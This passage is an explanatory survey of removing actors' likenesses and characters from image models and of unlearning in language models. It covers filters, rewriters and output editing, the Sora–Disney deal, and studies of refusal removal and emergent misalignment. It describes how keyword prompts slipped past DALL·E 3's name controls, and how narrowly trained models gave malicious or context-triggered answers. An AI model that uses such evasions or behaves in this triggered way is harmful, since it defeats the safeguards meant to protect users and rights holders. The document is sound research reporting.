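A separate ArcFace check compared faces before and after the edit, using the same prompts and random starting points. The average similarity was 0.160 for the targets and 0.760 for the adjacent people. These figures come from only 38 and 56 faces, and the software found no face in 20.8% of the target pictures. The reference faces were pictures from the unedited model, not photographs, and the model doesn't draw everyone consistently. Across three differently worded prompts, the similarity between its pictures of the same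 person ranged from about 0.15 to 0.66, depending on the person. For someone at the bottom of that range, a low score after erasure is weak evidence that the edit removed their likeness.

General image quality hardly changed. On 10,000 ordinary captions, FID rose from 15.71 to 16.11.

The sparse features seem to protect adjacent faces. Applying the same subtraction directly to the encoder's activations erased the targets slightly better, but reduced the similarity of adjacent faces from 0.848 to 0.722.

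The phrase "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% as much of the target signal as Musk's name, and "Founded SpaceX" produced 55%. In one example, CFS removed Musk from a portrait of "the CEO of Tesla". CFS subtracts any target signal it detects, while AdaVD's threshold would probably leave a partial match like this alone. If "Black Widow" activates Johansson's features in the same way, CFS could remove them and leave the rest of the character's representation in place. But captions often mention Musk's name and job together, and we don't know whether the text encoder links a film role to its performer as strongly.

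The text encoder can also place people unexpectedly close together. Obama's closest neighbours among the 100 celebrities were Michelle Obama, Joe Biden and then the actress Kerry Washington, perhaps because of her surname. An encoder that groups people partly by the words in their names may place actors some distance from their roles.

CFS is meant for a company that runs the model on its own servers. It doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone with a copy of the model and the code could turn it off.

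### How much the newer methods have improved

Erasing one celebrity now damages other celebrities less than it used to, but much of the improvement came before 2026. When Bruce Lee was erased, the FID for Tom Cruise was 71.20 with MACE, 28.54 with SPM and 13.11 with AdaVD, all from 2024. The covariance-aware method lowered it further to 5.89, a comparatively small improvement. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* took the older methods' figures from the AdaVD paper instead of rerunning the methods, so small differences are less certain.

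Most of this evidence also comes from an old model. CFS, the covariance-aware method and *I-CARE* all used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Saha and colleagues tested nothing newer than version 2.1. The newer methods may not transfer easily to models such as FLUX.1. Shivam and colleagues chose the ninth layer of the text encoder because it worked best in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The covariance-aware method edits cross-attention values, but FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers. Erasure is still possible in FLUX.1, since Grebe and colleagues erased people from it by name.

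These scores would also need to change to evaluate recasting. Suppose a researcher erased Harrison Ford and listed Indiana Jones as an adjacent identity. The ArcFace score falls with any change to an adjacent face, so a method that gave Jones a stranger's face would score worse than one that left him with Ford's. The researcher would have to count Jones's face as part of the target and check that his hat, jacket and whip were preserved.

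## Filters and licences: what image and video services do

A company that runs an image model on its own servers can limit what users receive without changing the model at all. If a user asks for Indiana Jones, the company can intervene at several points:

1. A name filter compares the prompt with a list of forbidden names and refuses the request if it finds one.
2. A prompt rewriter, usually a language model, replaces the name with a general description, such as "an adventurous archaeologist".
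3. A negative prompt lists things for the image model to steer away from during generation.
4. An output classifier checks the finished picture and blocks it if it contains a forbidden character or person.
5. An editing program replaces the offending part of the picture and keeps the rest.

These controls are easier to adjust than a model's weights, but they protect Harrison Ford only on the company's own service, because the underlying model can still draw him. Classifiers and editing programs can in principle catch Ford's face whatever the user typed, because they work on the picture, whereas name filters and rewriters work only on the prompt.

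### Characters who appear without their names

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CopyCat, a test built from 50 popular characters, including Batman, Iron Man, Mario and Elsa. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, judged whether each picture showed the character, with 82.5% accuracy.

The open model Playground v2.5 drew about 60% of the characters when prompted with their names, and about 48% when given 60-word descriptions that left the names out. Five well-chosen keywords worked almost as well as a long description, and twenty worked better. The words "videogame, plumber" alone consistently produced Mario.

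The team found these keywords by asking a language model for words about each character's appearance, then ranking them by how often they occurred alongside the character's name in a large collection of text. Image captions from LAION, a public dataset used to train many image models, gave better keywords than collections of ordinary text. This suggests that the image models learned the associations from captions.

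DALL·E 3, then OpenAI's image model, refused prompts that named a character, but some long descriptions of characters got past its controls. It also used a prompt rewriter, which He and colleagues imitated by giving GPT-4 the rewriting instructions that researchers had extracted from DALL·E. Rewriting often failed. The rewritten prompt for Mario, for example, still included a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls.

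The table shows how many of the 50 characters Playground v2.5 drew under different controls, averaged over three runs.

| Negative prompt | Prompt is the character's name | Prompt is rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten associated keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting alone removed about half of the characters, and the best combination removed about 86%. The same combination was less effective on VideoFusion, a video model, where it reduced the number of characters from 28.3 to 11.3.

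The arithmetic of negative prompts helps to explain why the character's name worked so much better after rewriting. At each step, the program combines two noise estimates:

ε̃ = ε̂(z, t, n) + g[ε̂(z, t, c) − ε̂(z, t, n)]

c is the encoded prompt, n is the encoded negative prompt, and g is the guidance strength, usually well above 1. If both prompts are "Mario", the bracket is zero and the result is the model's ordinary estimate for "Mario". The negative prompt cancels the extra push towards Mario but doesn't remove him. Rewriting the prompt makes c and n differ, so the program can steer away from whatever is specific to the name.

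A company could use the same arithmetic to try to recast a role, with "Indiana Jones" as the prompt and "Harrison Ford" as the negative prompt. Suppose the noise estimates combined like the vectors in the earlier two-number example, where the role prompt produced (1.06, 0.95) for face and costume and the actor's name produced (1, 0). With g = 7.5 and no negative prompt, the result would be (7.95, 7.13). With Ford's name as the negative prompt, it would be (1.45, 7.13), which keeps the whole costume and less than a fifth of the face. Real noise estimates don't divide so neatly, and CopyCat's negative prompts contain the names of characters, not actors. But the experiment would take little compute, because it needs no training.

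He and colleagues also measured whether users still got roughly what they wanted. For Mickey Mouse, for example, a model estimated the probability that the picture showed "a cartoon mouse". The average score rose from 0.75 with no controls to 0.81 with the best combination, so the controls apparently didn't ruin the pictures. This test is reasonable for a studio that wants its character removed, but not for a recasting, because a picture of an anonymous hero in a cape could score well without being recognisable as any particular character.

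The negative prompts depend on knowing which character the user has in mind. The main experiments assume the character is known, although the paper also tries two ways of detecting it. For a live-action character, the company would also need to know who played the role, and for James Bond it would need a list of performers.

### Choosing the most ordinary picture

Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, start from the idea that copyright gives more protection to unusual designs than to ordinary ones. They define the originality of a picture c, relative to a prompt x, as its average distance from the pictures that the prompt would normally produce:

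Originality(c | x) = E[d(c, y)], with y drawn from P(y | x)

The distance d between two pictures is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Mickey Mouse is far from most pictures of "a mouse", so he has high originality. Nobody knows the true distribution of pictures, so the method samples from an image model instead.

Their full system, PREGen, works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the prompt to remove names and distinctive features.
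2. It then writes several different versions of the rewritten prompt.
3. The image model generates a picture for each version, with a negative prompt.
4. The program calculates each picture's average distance from the others and delivers the picture with the lowest average.

When the user typed a character's name, PREGen produced fewer than half as many copyrighted characters on CopyCat as prompt rewriting with negative prompts did. When the user typed only a description, PREGen prevented almost all copyrighted characters from appearing.

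The selection in step 4 works only if most of the pictures are harmless. Suppose the model draws five archaeologists, four with strangers' faces and one with Ford's. If the strangers are 0.4 from one another and 0.6 from Ford, each stranger's average distance is (3 × 0.4 + 0.6)/4 = 0.45 and Ford's is 0.6, so the program delivers a stranger. If instead four of the pictures show Ford, at a distance of 0.1 from one another, and one shows a stranger at 0.6 from all of them, each picture of Ford has an average distance of 0.225 and the stranger's is 0.6, so the program delivers Ford.

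Chiba-Okabe and Su acknowledge this problem and report that "Italian plumber" seems to be strongly associated with Mario. They vary the rewritten prompts partly to avoid such phrases. "Archaeologist with a whip and a fedora" is probably another such phrase, and rewording it won't help much if every version still contains the whip and the hat.

### Changing the face in a finished picture

Many services now let users upload a picture and ask for changes. Das, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?*, tested whether erasure inside the model prevents such a service from returning a celebrity's face. They used an unedited model to generate 50 pictures of each of six celebrities, including Angelina Jolie and Brad Pitt. They then converted each picture into noise and had versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 rebuild it with an empty prompt.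 Each version had undergone erasure with UCE, MACE or a third method, Moderator.

The GIPHY Celebrity Detector recognised the supposedly erased celebrity in 86% to 100% of the rebuilt pictures, compared with 84% to 94% when nothing had been erased from the model. Das and colleagues take this to mean that the methods did not actually erase the faces, because a model that had lost a concept should never produce it.

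That conclusion is probably too strong. The noise in this test comes from the uploaded picture and carries a lot of information about it, so a model might rebuild a stranger's face just as well without having learned it in training. The experiment does show that erasing a name gives little protection on a service that accepts uploads. A user who uploads a still of Indiana Jones supplies Ford's face directly, and UCE and MACE change only how the model responds to text.

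Das and colleagues propose to edit the finished picture instead. Their program, AntiMirror, comes closer to a recasting than any of the erasure methods tested in earlier sections:

1. It finds the face and separates it from the background.
2. A detector checks whether the face belongs to a listed celebrity.
3. If it does, the program maps the eyes, nose, lips and chin, and changes their shapes and positions.
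4. A neural network redraws the face from the altered map.
5. The program blends the new face into the original picture.

Clothes and background stay almost untouched, so a picture of Ford as Indiana Jones would keep its hat, jacket and whip.

The team compared AntiMirror with SDEdit, an older method that adds noise to the whole picture and regenerates it from a prompt such as "random man". SDEdit removed the celebrities but changed much else. It gave Brad Pitt a hat and closed his eyes, and it turned Taylor Swift into something like a hand-drawn cartoon. AntiMirror changed the pictures less. Its LPIPS distances were 0.28 to 0.40, compared with 0.37 to 0.61 for SDEdit.

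At first, AntiMirror seemed not to work at all, because its CLIP scores were about the same as those of the unedited pictures. The celebrity detector gave a very different result:

| Celebrity | CLIP score before | CLIP score after | Detector before | Detector after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelina Jolie | 0.25 | 0.24 | 100% | 23% |
| Taylor Swift | 0.23 | 0.22 | 99% | 5% |
| Brad Pitt | 0.26 | 0.23 | 97% | 0% |
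| Elon Musk | 0.26 | 0.27 | 99% | 3% |
| Donald Trump | 0.24 | 0.25 | 99% | 0% |
| Joe Biden | 0.24 | 0.27 | 99% | 5% |

For Musk, Trump and Biden, the CLIP score rose slightly even though the detector almost never recognised them afterwards. AntiMirror preserves their usual clothes and hair, which can keep the score high. Changes in clothes and backgrounds may therefore partly explain how methods have ranked by CLIP score.

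The detector is better suited to faces, but it also has limits. In two parts of the same paper, it recognised Musk in 84% and 99% of pictures from the unprotected pipeline, so small differences in its scores mean little. It can identify only the celebrities on its list. AntiMirror also changes the features that face-recognition software relies on, so a fan might still recognise the actor in a picture with a low score.

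### Replacing whatever breaks the rules

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *REVISION*, extend this approach from celebrities to characters, weapons and other content. Their system, ReVision, gives the finished picture and a written policy to a vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each violation, the model describes what it found, suggests a safe replacement and marks the area with a box. An editing model then makes the replacement.

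The box solves a problem with the editing model, which sometimes spreads a change to similar objects nearby. Without it, replacing Brad Pitt also altered a man standing next to him. If M marks the places that the editor wants to change and G marks the inside of the box, ReVision changes only

M′ = M ∧ G

which means the places that belong to both. On pictures with several people or objects, this reduced the LPIPS distance outside the boxes from 0.166 to 0.058.

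In a test on 800 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, ReVision's detector found the correct type of violation in 99.8% of the pictures of copyrighted characters but only 82.9% of those of public figures. Characters may be easier to detect because a costume provides more clues than a face. If so, a service that relies on such a detector would miss performers' likenesses more often than the characters they play.

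After editing, the celebrity detector's confidence in the original person fell to zero for Pitt, Trump, Biden and Musk. On 100 pictures of ten characters, the score on CopyCat's test for a specific identity fell from 1.00 to 0.02. In a study of 35 students, participants still recognised the forbidden content in 15.4% of their judgements of edited pictures, or 10.2% excluding vague answers such as "superhero", compared with about 96% for unedited pictures. The students saw only 18 edited pictures, which also covered drugs, weapons and nudity, so we can conclude little about characters in particular.

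ReVision removes the character as well as the actor's face. It turned Thor into "warrior", Iron Man into "robot" and the Hulk into "green monster". This might satisfy a studio that wants its characters removed, but it would not satisfy someone who has licensed Thor. The policy's rules could also conflict for a picture of Robert Downey Jr. in Iron Man's armour with the visor open, since the rule for celebrities calls for a random man and the rule for characters calls for a robot.

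The system could be adapted for recasting, because Singh and colleagues let the provider choose the replacements. A provider could ask for "Thor with a different face" and limit the box to the head, though Singh and colleagues don't report trying this. Recasting would also take time, since detection with Gemini takes about seven seconds per picture and each edit takes another one or two.

### Where Disney and OpenAI drew the line

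In December 2025, Disney announced a three-year agreement that would let users of Sora and ChatGPT generate more than 200 "animated, masked and creature characters". The agreement also covered costumes, props, vehicles and settings but excluded performers' likenesses and voices.

The companies thus avoided having to separate a live-action character from an actor. They instead announced "animated or illustrated versions" of characters whose faces are visible in the films, such as Han Solo, Luke Skywalker, Leia, Thor and Loki. They listed Iron Man, Deadpool and Darth Vader under the same heading even though these characters wear masks, perhaps because all three also take them off in the films.

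A rule about drawing style is probably easier to enforce than a rule about resemblance, because a classifier can usually tell a cartoon from a photograph, but it's much harder to decide whether a man in a black waistcoat looks too much like Harrison Ford. A drawing can still contain a likeness, as a good caricature does. If Sora had drawn Han Solo with Ford's jaw and crooked smile, the picture would have met the style rule but broken the likeness rule.

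Disney's exclusion of its actors' faces from the licence is weak evidence about what the technology could do. Disney may not have had the right to license those faces, in which case it would have excluded them even if the model could perfectly separate a character from the actor.

The feature apparently never ran, so we can't judge how well the arrangement would have worked. Disney expected it to start in early 2026, and the announcement made the deal subject to final agreements and board approval. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora and that the two companies were winding down their partnership, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). 404 Media's *Disney's Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Revolutionize Hollywood* reported that Disney pulled out before users could make anything with its characters. The Express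 Tribune's *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal ends as Sora shuts down* (2026) said the companies never finalised the deal and no money changed hands, and *Disney cancels $1 billion OpenAI partnership amid Sora shutdown plans* cited a Financial Times report that the deal never got started.

Disney hasn't ruled out a similar arrangement with another company. A spokesperson told Screen Daily that it would continue to work with AI platforms that respect intellectual property and creators' rights.

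### Bryan Cranston and Sora 2

When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in autumn 2025, its policy was to generate a real person's voice or likeness only if that person had opted in. But some Sora 2 videos reproduced the likeness of Bryan Cranston, the actor best known for playing Walter White in *Breaking Bad*, without his consent.

Cranston alerted SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union. On 20 October 2025, he and the union issued a joint statement with OpenAI, several talent agencies and the agencies' trade association. According to the statement, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduced, Sora 2 had generated his voice and likeness in some outputs during its invitation-only release. OpenAI expressed regret for these "unintentional generations" and strengthened its controls. In TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA,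 Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*, Cranston said he was concerned for all performers whose work and identity could be misused in this way.

The statement's account of the incident doesn't mention a role, so it is unclear whether users had typed "Bryan Cranston" or "Walter White". A filter for people's names would stop the first prompt but not the second, which could easily produce Cranston's face.

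OpenAI treated characters differently from people. According to Film Stories' *Disney, Sora, and an AI bullet dodged*, OpenAI first suggested letting studios opt out, and later introduced error messages for some prompts that asked for their characters. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, complained in a statement quoted by MPR News (2025) that infringing videos had spread on Sora and social media. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA said that rightsholders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material.

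Walter White would have fallen under both policies. An opt-out rule for characters would have let Sora draw him unless the studio objected, but the opt-in rule for people would have barred it from using Bryan Cranston's face without the actor's consent. Unless Cranston agreed, the service would have had to give the character a different face or refuse the request.

### What outsiders can learn from a service's pictures

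Hubschmann published the archaeologist test, which produced Harrison Ford's face, on 3 April 2025, soon after OpenAI gave GPT-4o the ability to generate images. The result reveals little about what controls OpenAI had at the time, except that they didn't stop this picture. A name filter couldn't have stopped it, because the prompt contained no name.

One reader, sothatsit, objected that the prompt was too vague to be a fair test. Adding the words "Indian female" made ChatGPT produce an entirely new character. The model could therefore draw a different archaeologist with a whip, but this doesn't show that it could recast Indiana Jones, since the new prompt described somebody else. A better comparison would keep the man, the period and the costume the same, and ask only for an unknown actor's face.

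One clear picture of Ford is enough to show that a service's model can still produce his likeness, unless the user supplied it in an uploaded picture. If the service draws a stranger instead, there are many possible explanations. A rewriter may have removed the character's name, a negative prompt may have steered the model away from Ford, or an editing program may have replaced his face in the finished image. The company may also have changed the model or its training data, as Aerni and colleagues suspected when ChatGPT redrew film posters with the wrong faces.

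The difference may also be chance. In the Straight Dope thread, the same prompt produced Ford through Sora and a stranger through 4o. If each service drew Ford half the time, exactly one of the two pictures would show him in half of all such comparisons, even with identical filters. Larger samples make chance a less likely explanation. If a service draws Ford in one picture out of five, ten pictures will all miss him about 11% of the time, and it takes 21 pictures to bring that below 1%. But even a thousand pictures of strangers wouldn't show whether the company had changed the model or put a filter around it.

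Refusals are slightly more informative. A refusal before generation starts suggests a check on the prompt, while one after a picture has begun to appear suggests a check on the output. In one of ReVision's tests, GPT-4o replaced Gemini as the detector and identified the right category in 61.5% of the pictures of public figures. An open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, managed 60.4%. GPT-4o had declined to answer for 40 of the pictures, while Qwen never refused and often failed to recognise less prominent people, so without a record of the refusals, their similar scores would have made them look equally bad at recognising faces.

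No one seems to have published a systematic test of how services handle live-action characters in late 2026. gen-ai.news' *I Turned Jordan Drake Into a Knight Using ChatGPT’s New Image Model* (2026) covers a related feature, a September update meant to keep people in uploaded photographs recognisable. The photography site PetaPixel tested it by turning a member of its staff into a medieval knight. A user could presumably try to recast Indiana Jones by uploading a new face for him, but that would be harder because the model would have to override the face it already associates with the role.

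Prompt rewriting also makes these services harder to test. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that rewriting can add details before the model draws anything, and warns against treating a bad picture or the chatbot's own explanation as proof of the cause. It advises users to inspect the rewritten prompt where a service makes it available. In a test using Indiana Jones, that prompt would at least show whether the image model had received his name.

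## What this implies for restricting one behaviour of a model

A targeted behavioural restriction stops a model from doing one thing and leaves the rest of its behaviour the same. A bank might want its chatbot to stop recommending particular investments but still explain how shares and bonds work. Similarly, an actor might want an image model to stop drawing his face but still draw Indiana Jones.

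The image experiments suggest an argument that such restrictions will often fail:

1. A developer has to specify the unwanted behaviour with names or examples, such as a few thousand questions about which shares to buy.
2. Prompts that don't resemble those examples can lead to the same behaviour. A customer who asks for a sample retirement plan might still get a list of shares, just as "Ethan Hunt" still produced Tom Cruise after some erasures.
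3. The developer can widen the restriction to cover retirement plans, but the chatbot may then stop explaining pensions, much as erasing Mickey Mouse also removed Minnie.
4. A test that only uses questions like the original examples won't reveal either problem.

Some of the image findings don't carry over to language models. The erasure formulas depend on how image models process prompts, and a face is easier to define than a behaviour. Viewers can usually agree on whether a picture shows Harrison Ford, but the bank's staff may disagree about whether praising index funds counts as a recommendation. Efficacy, specificity and generality are still the right things to measure, and several groups have measured them in language models. In the best-known experiment, researchers tried to remove a fictional character.

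### Removing Harry Potter from a language model

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, behave as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books. The obvious method, penalising the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the books, works badly because most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If a character says "my name is Harry", the penalty mainly damages the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is". And if the penalty makes "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model switches to "Hermione".

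The model therefore needs a harmless word to predict instead. Eldan and Russinovich call this the generic prediction, meaning the word that a model with no knowledge of the books would choose. They estimate it as follows:

1. Train a copy of the model further on the books, which makes it even more likely to produce words from them. This copy is the reinforced model.
2. Have GPT-4 list distinctive expressions from the books, with an ordinary substitute for each. The list has about 1,500 entries, such as "Jon" for "Harry" and "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts".
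3. Make these substitutions in each passage, and record the original model's score for every possible next word.
4. Lower the score of any word that the reinforced model scores more highly. The word with the highest remaining score is the generic prediction.
5. Train the original model to predict these generic words when it reads the unaltered passages.

The fourth step uses the formula

v_generic = v_baseline − α ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

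where v_baseline and v_reinforced are the two models' lists of scores, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and α is 5. Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a score of 6 and "his" a score of 4, and the reinforced model gives them 7 and 4. The new score for "Ron" is 6 − 5 × 1 = 1, so "his" wins. But if the reinforced model happens to score "Ron" slightly lower, perhaps because it now prefers "Hermione", the formula leaves "Ron" at 6. The substitutions in the second step help to prevent this.

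The final training took about one hour on one graphics processor, compared with 184,000 processor-hours for the original model. GPT-4 scored how much familiarity with the books the model showed when continuing 300 prompts, and the score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. General abilities hardly changed. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the score fell from 0.577 to 0.557.

When Eldan and Russinovich asked the altered model who Harry Potter was, it called him "a British actor, writer, and director". The model had probably learned to treat "Harry Potter" like any other English name, and many online biographies begin with a description like this. The answer could also be a trace of Daniel Radcliffe, the British actor who played the character. Either way, the model made up a person to replace the character, as image models make up a face for an unfamiliar name. A developer who removes an answer therefore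 also has to consider what will replace it. For example, a bank's chatbot that has been trained to stop recommending real companies might recommend imaginary ones instead.

### What the altered model still knew

Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. When asked for famous fictional schools, for instance, the model listed Hogwarts but attributed it to another series. They also warned that their method might remove knowledge from other sources, such as Wikipedia articles about the books, and they released the model so that others could test it.

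*The Boy Who Survived* (Shostack, 2024) tested whether a model had forgotten Harry Potter by prompting it with words closely associated with the books. Two of the first ten answers named Harry Potter, and two others came close. In one, the model correctly explained that a "muggle" is a person without magic in the Harry Potter series, but gave the author as Terry Pratchett. Ten prompts are too few to estimate a rate, but they are enough to show that the model could still produce the name. This is the same problem as concept residue in image models.

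A larger study found that the result depended heavily on the kind of test. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that the altered model's familiarity score was 77% lower than the original's, and the score stayed lower when the prompts were translated into Spanish and Russian. But the score mostly counts words specific to Harry Potter, which the altered model was trained to avoid. Most of the difference disappeared on trivia questions with two possible answers, where the model only had to reply "A" or "B". On trivia questions with short written answers, the altered model did better than the original.

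Lynch and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the correct answer from a model's internal activations. The probes worked as well on the altered model as on the original for easy questions, with only a small gap for hard ones. A probe can find information that a model never uses, so this result alone would be weak evidence. Together with the trivia results, it strongly suggests that much of the knowledge remained usable.

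Yet the training also damaged knowledge of things outside the books. Familiarity fell in four of five related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. Some people would want a model without Harry Potter to lose the films too, but the loss of English mythology is clearly collateral damage. The restriction was both too narrow and too broad, because it left the trivia in place and removed some of the mythology.

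### Knowledge that returns with further training

Companies often train a finished model further on their own documents, and this can undo unlearning even if the documents don't contain the removed information. Hu, Fu and colleagues (*Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, 2024) used unlearning to remove Harry Potter from a language model, then trained it on passages that never mention Hermione Granger. Afterwards, the model could again name her as the character who campaigns for the rights of house-elves. This kind of recovery succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and heavier unlearning made it harder. They conclude that current methods suppress a model's outputs instead of removing the underlying information. Their model had received extra training on Harry Potter before the unlearning, so the exact rates may not apply to other models.

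In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that whether further training restores forgotten knowledge depends more on the form of the sentences than on their subject. Using questions and answers about invented authors, they made a model forget some of the authors' names. Training on other facts about the same authors restored few of the names, while training on similarly worded questions about different authors restored many more. An earlier benchmark had concluded that the topic was decisive, but its on-topic datasets were larger, so the models had also received more training on them.

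This complicates the search for associated prompts. A person listing associations will think of Harrison Ford's roles, or of pensions for investment advice, but a model may connect two sentences because they have the same structure. Developers can also use this. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the material in many ways before unlearning it, less of it returned and the model's other abilities declined less. Diversified Unlearning applied a similar idea to image models, with mixed results for Mario.

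### Instructions and filters

A company can also restrict a language model without retraining it, as image services do. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) instructed several models to answer as if they had never known the Harry Potter books. This halved the familiarity score of the small Llama 2 model that Eldan and Russinovich had used, though even brief retraining worked better. GPT-4 followed the same instruction so well that it scored lower than the retrained Llama 2. Because the models differ, this doesn't show that an instruction is better than retraining, but instructions evidently work better on a stronger model.

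The instruction also lowered the small model's score on HellaSwag, a benchmark unrelated to Harry Potter, from 0.577 to 0.189. Retraining caused a much smaller drop. An instruction doesn't change a model's weights, but it can still change how the model responds on unrelated tasks.

On the questions about invented authors, the instruction had no effect, but a filter that searched each answer for the authors' names blocked between 92% and 100% of the answers it should have, depending on the number of authors, and let all the others through. Names are easy to search for, but investment advice has no fixed vocabulary, so the bank would need a classifier, which can block harmless answers too. When Thaker and colleagues used the small Llama 2 model to judge the answers for ten forgotten authors, it flagged nearly all the answers that should have been blocked but let through only about 10% of the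 harmless ones.

### When removing one behaviour changes others

An experiment on refusals is the closest language-model equivalent to erasing one face and damaging others. Developers train chatbots to decline certain requests, but some customers, such as a security company whose staff often ask about computer attacks, need fewer refusals. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tried to remove refusals in one subject and keep them everywhere else. They collected a model's refusals in that subject and trained the model to make them less likely.

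The table shows how often two open models refused test prompts in three subjects, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Safety" here is a category of harmful requests. For the rows marked "with examples", the researchers also trained the model on refusals from the other subjects, to preserve those refusals.

| Refusals removed in | Safety | Cybersecurity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B: none | 94.0 | 67.0 | 96.5 |
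| Cybersecurity | 64.0 | 6.0 | 94.5 |
| Safety | 36.6 | 10.0 | 39.5 |
| Safety, with examples | 40.9 | 69.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 7B: none | 98.0 | 93.0 | 100 |
| Cybersecurity | 91.0 | 10.0 | 94.5 |
| Safety | 18.3 | 13.0 | 62.0 |
| Safety, with examples | 16.1 | 55.0 | 70.0 |

Removing safety refusals from Mistral reduced cybersecurity refusals even more than safety refusals, although cybersecurity wasn't the target. The added examples fully restored the cybersecurity refusals in Mistral but only partly in Qwen, and neither model recovered all of its refusals about bias. When the researchers removed safety refusals without the added examples, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about one point or less, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the lost refusals.

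Mushtaq and colleagues then measured how similarly the original Mistral model represented the different subjects. Cybersecurity was closest to safety, while safety overlapped with all the other subjects. This matches how far the changes spread, as the entanglement explanation predicts. But the comparison rests on only two target subjects, and safety is such a broad category that it would probably overlap with the others under any measure. Similarity also predicted damage poorly in the image experiments by Benitez Pereira and colleagues.

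### Narrow training that spreads

The effects of training can also spread when it adds a behaviour instead of restricting one. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% is the better estimate of how far the behaviour spread. This is only indirect evidence about restrictions, but it shows that a developer can't assume training on one narrow task will affect only that task.

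Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and found a feature linked to a toxic character. Strengthening this feature made the ordinary model malicious, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. On this account, training on insecure code activates a character the model learned in its original training, and the model then answers every other question as that character too.

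In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the spread is more local than this. They measured how far each test prompt was from the training examples inside the model before any harmful training. Prompts closer to the examples later received more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that had simply been told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The correlation is somewhat inflated because the researchers averaged the prompts in small groups and reported the layer with the best result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activations before training partly predict which questions will get misaligned answers.

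Li and colleagues also tested whether different harmful datasets produce the same internal change. They took the direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. The second model's rate of malicious answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. This is strong evidence against a single internal mechanism for all bad behaviour. A toxic character may still exist, and prompts close to the training examples may activate it more strongly. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) regard the question as open because the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data.

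The local account is more encouraging for a developer. If the side effects of a restriction are strongest near its training examples, the developer at least knows where to look for them first.

### Whether behaviours are easier to separate than a face and a role

One objection to the argument is that Harrison Ford and Indiana Jones are an extreme case, because an image model's training data almost never shows the character without Ford's face. A language model's training data includes many explanations of bonds that don't recommend any, and many recommendations without explanations, which is good evidence that explaining and recommending are different things.

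The limits of emergent misalignment support this objection. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models also usually learned the narrow skill before misalignment appeared. In one run, the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task after eight of 40 training steps, with no detectable change in its other answers. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping training early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. The refusal experiment provides one similar case, in which Qwen lost most of its cybersecurity refusals but kept most of those about safety and bias.

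A clean result on a standard test can be misleading. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training a DeepSeek model and a large Qwen model early, then tested them with more demanding prompts. The DeepSeek model did about as well as a version trained on secure code, but the Qwen model behaved like its fully trained version.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar problem with a different remedy. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no malicious answers to ordinary questions. But when they changed the road trip in a question about boredom to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were malicious. Setting a question about making quick money in the maritime industry raised the rate from 0% to 4.3%. The model had apparently learned from the harmless recipes to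 limit the bad behaviour to fish and the sea.

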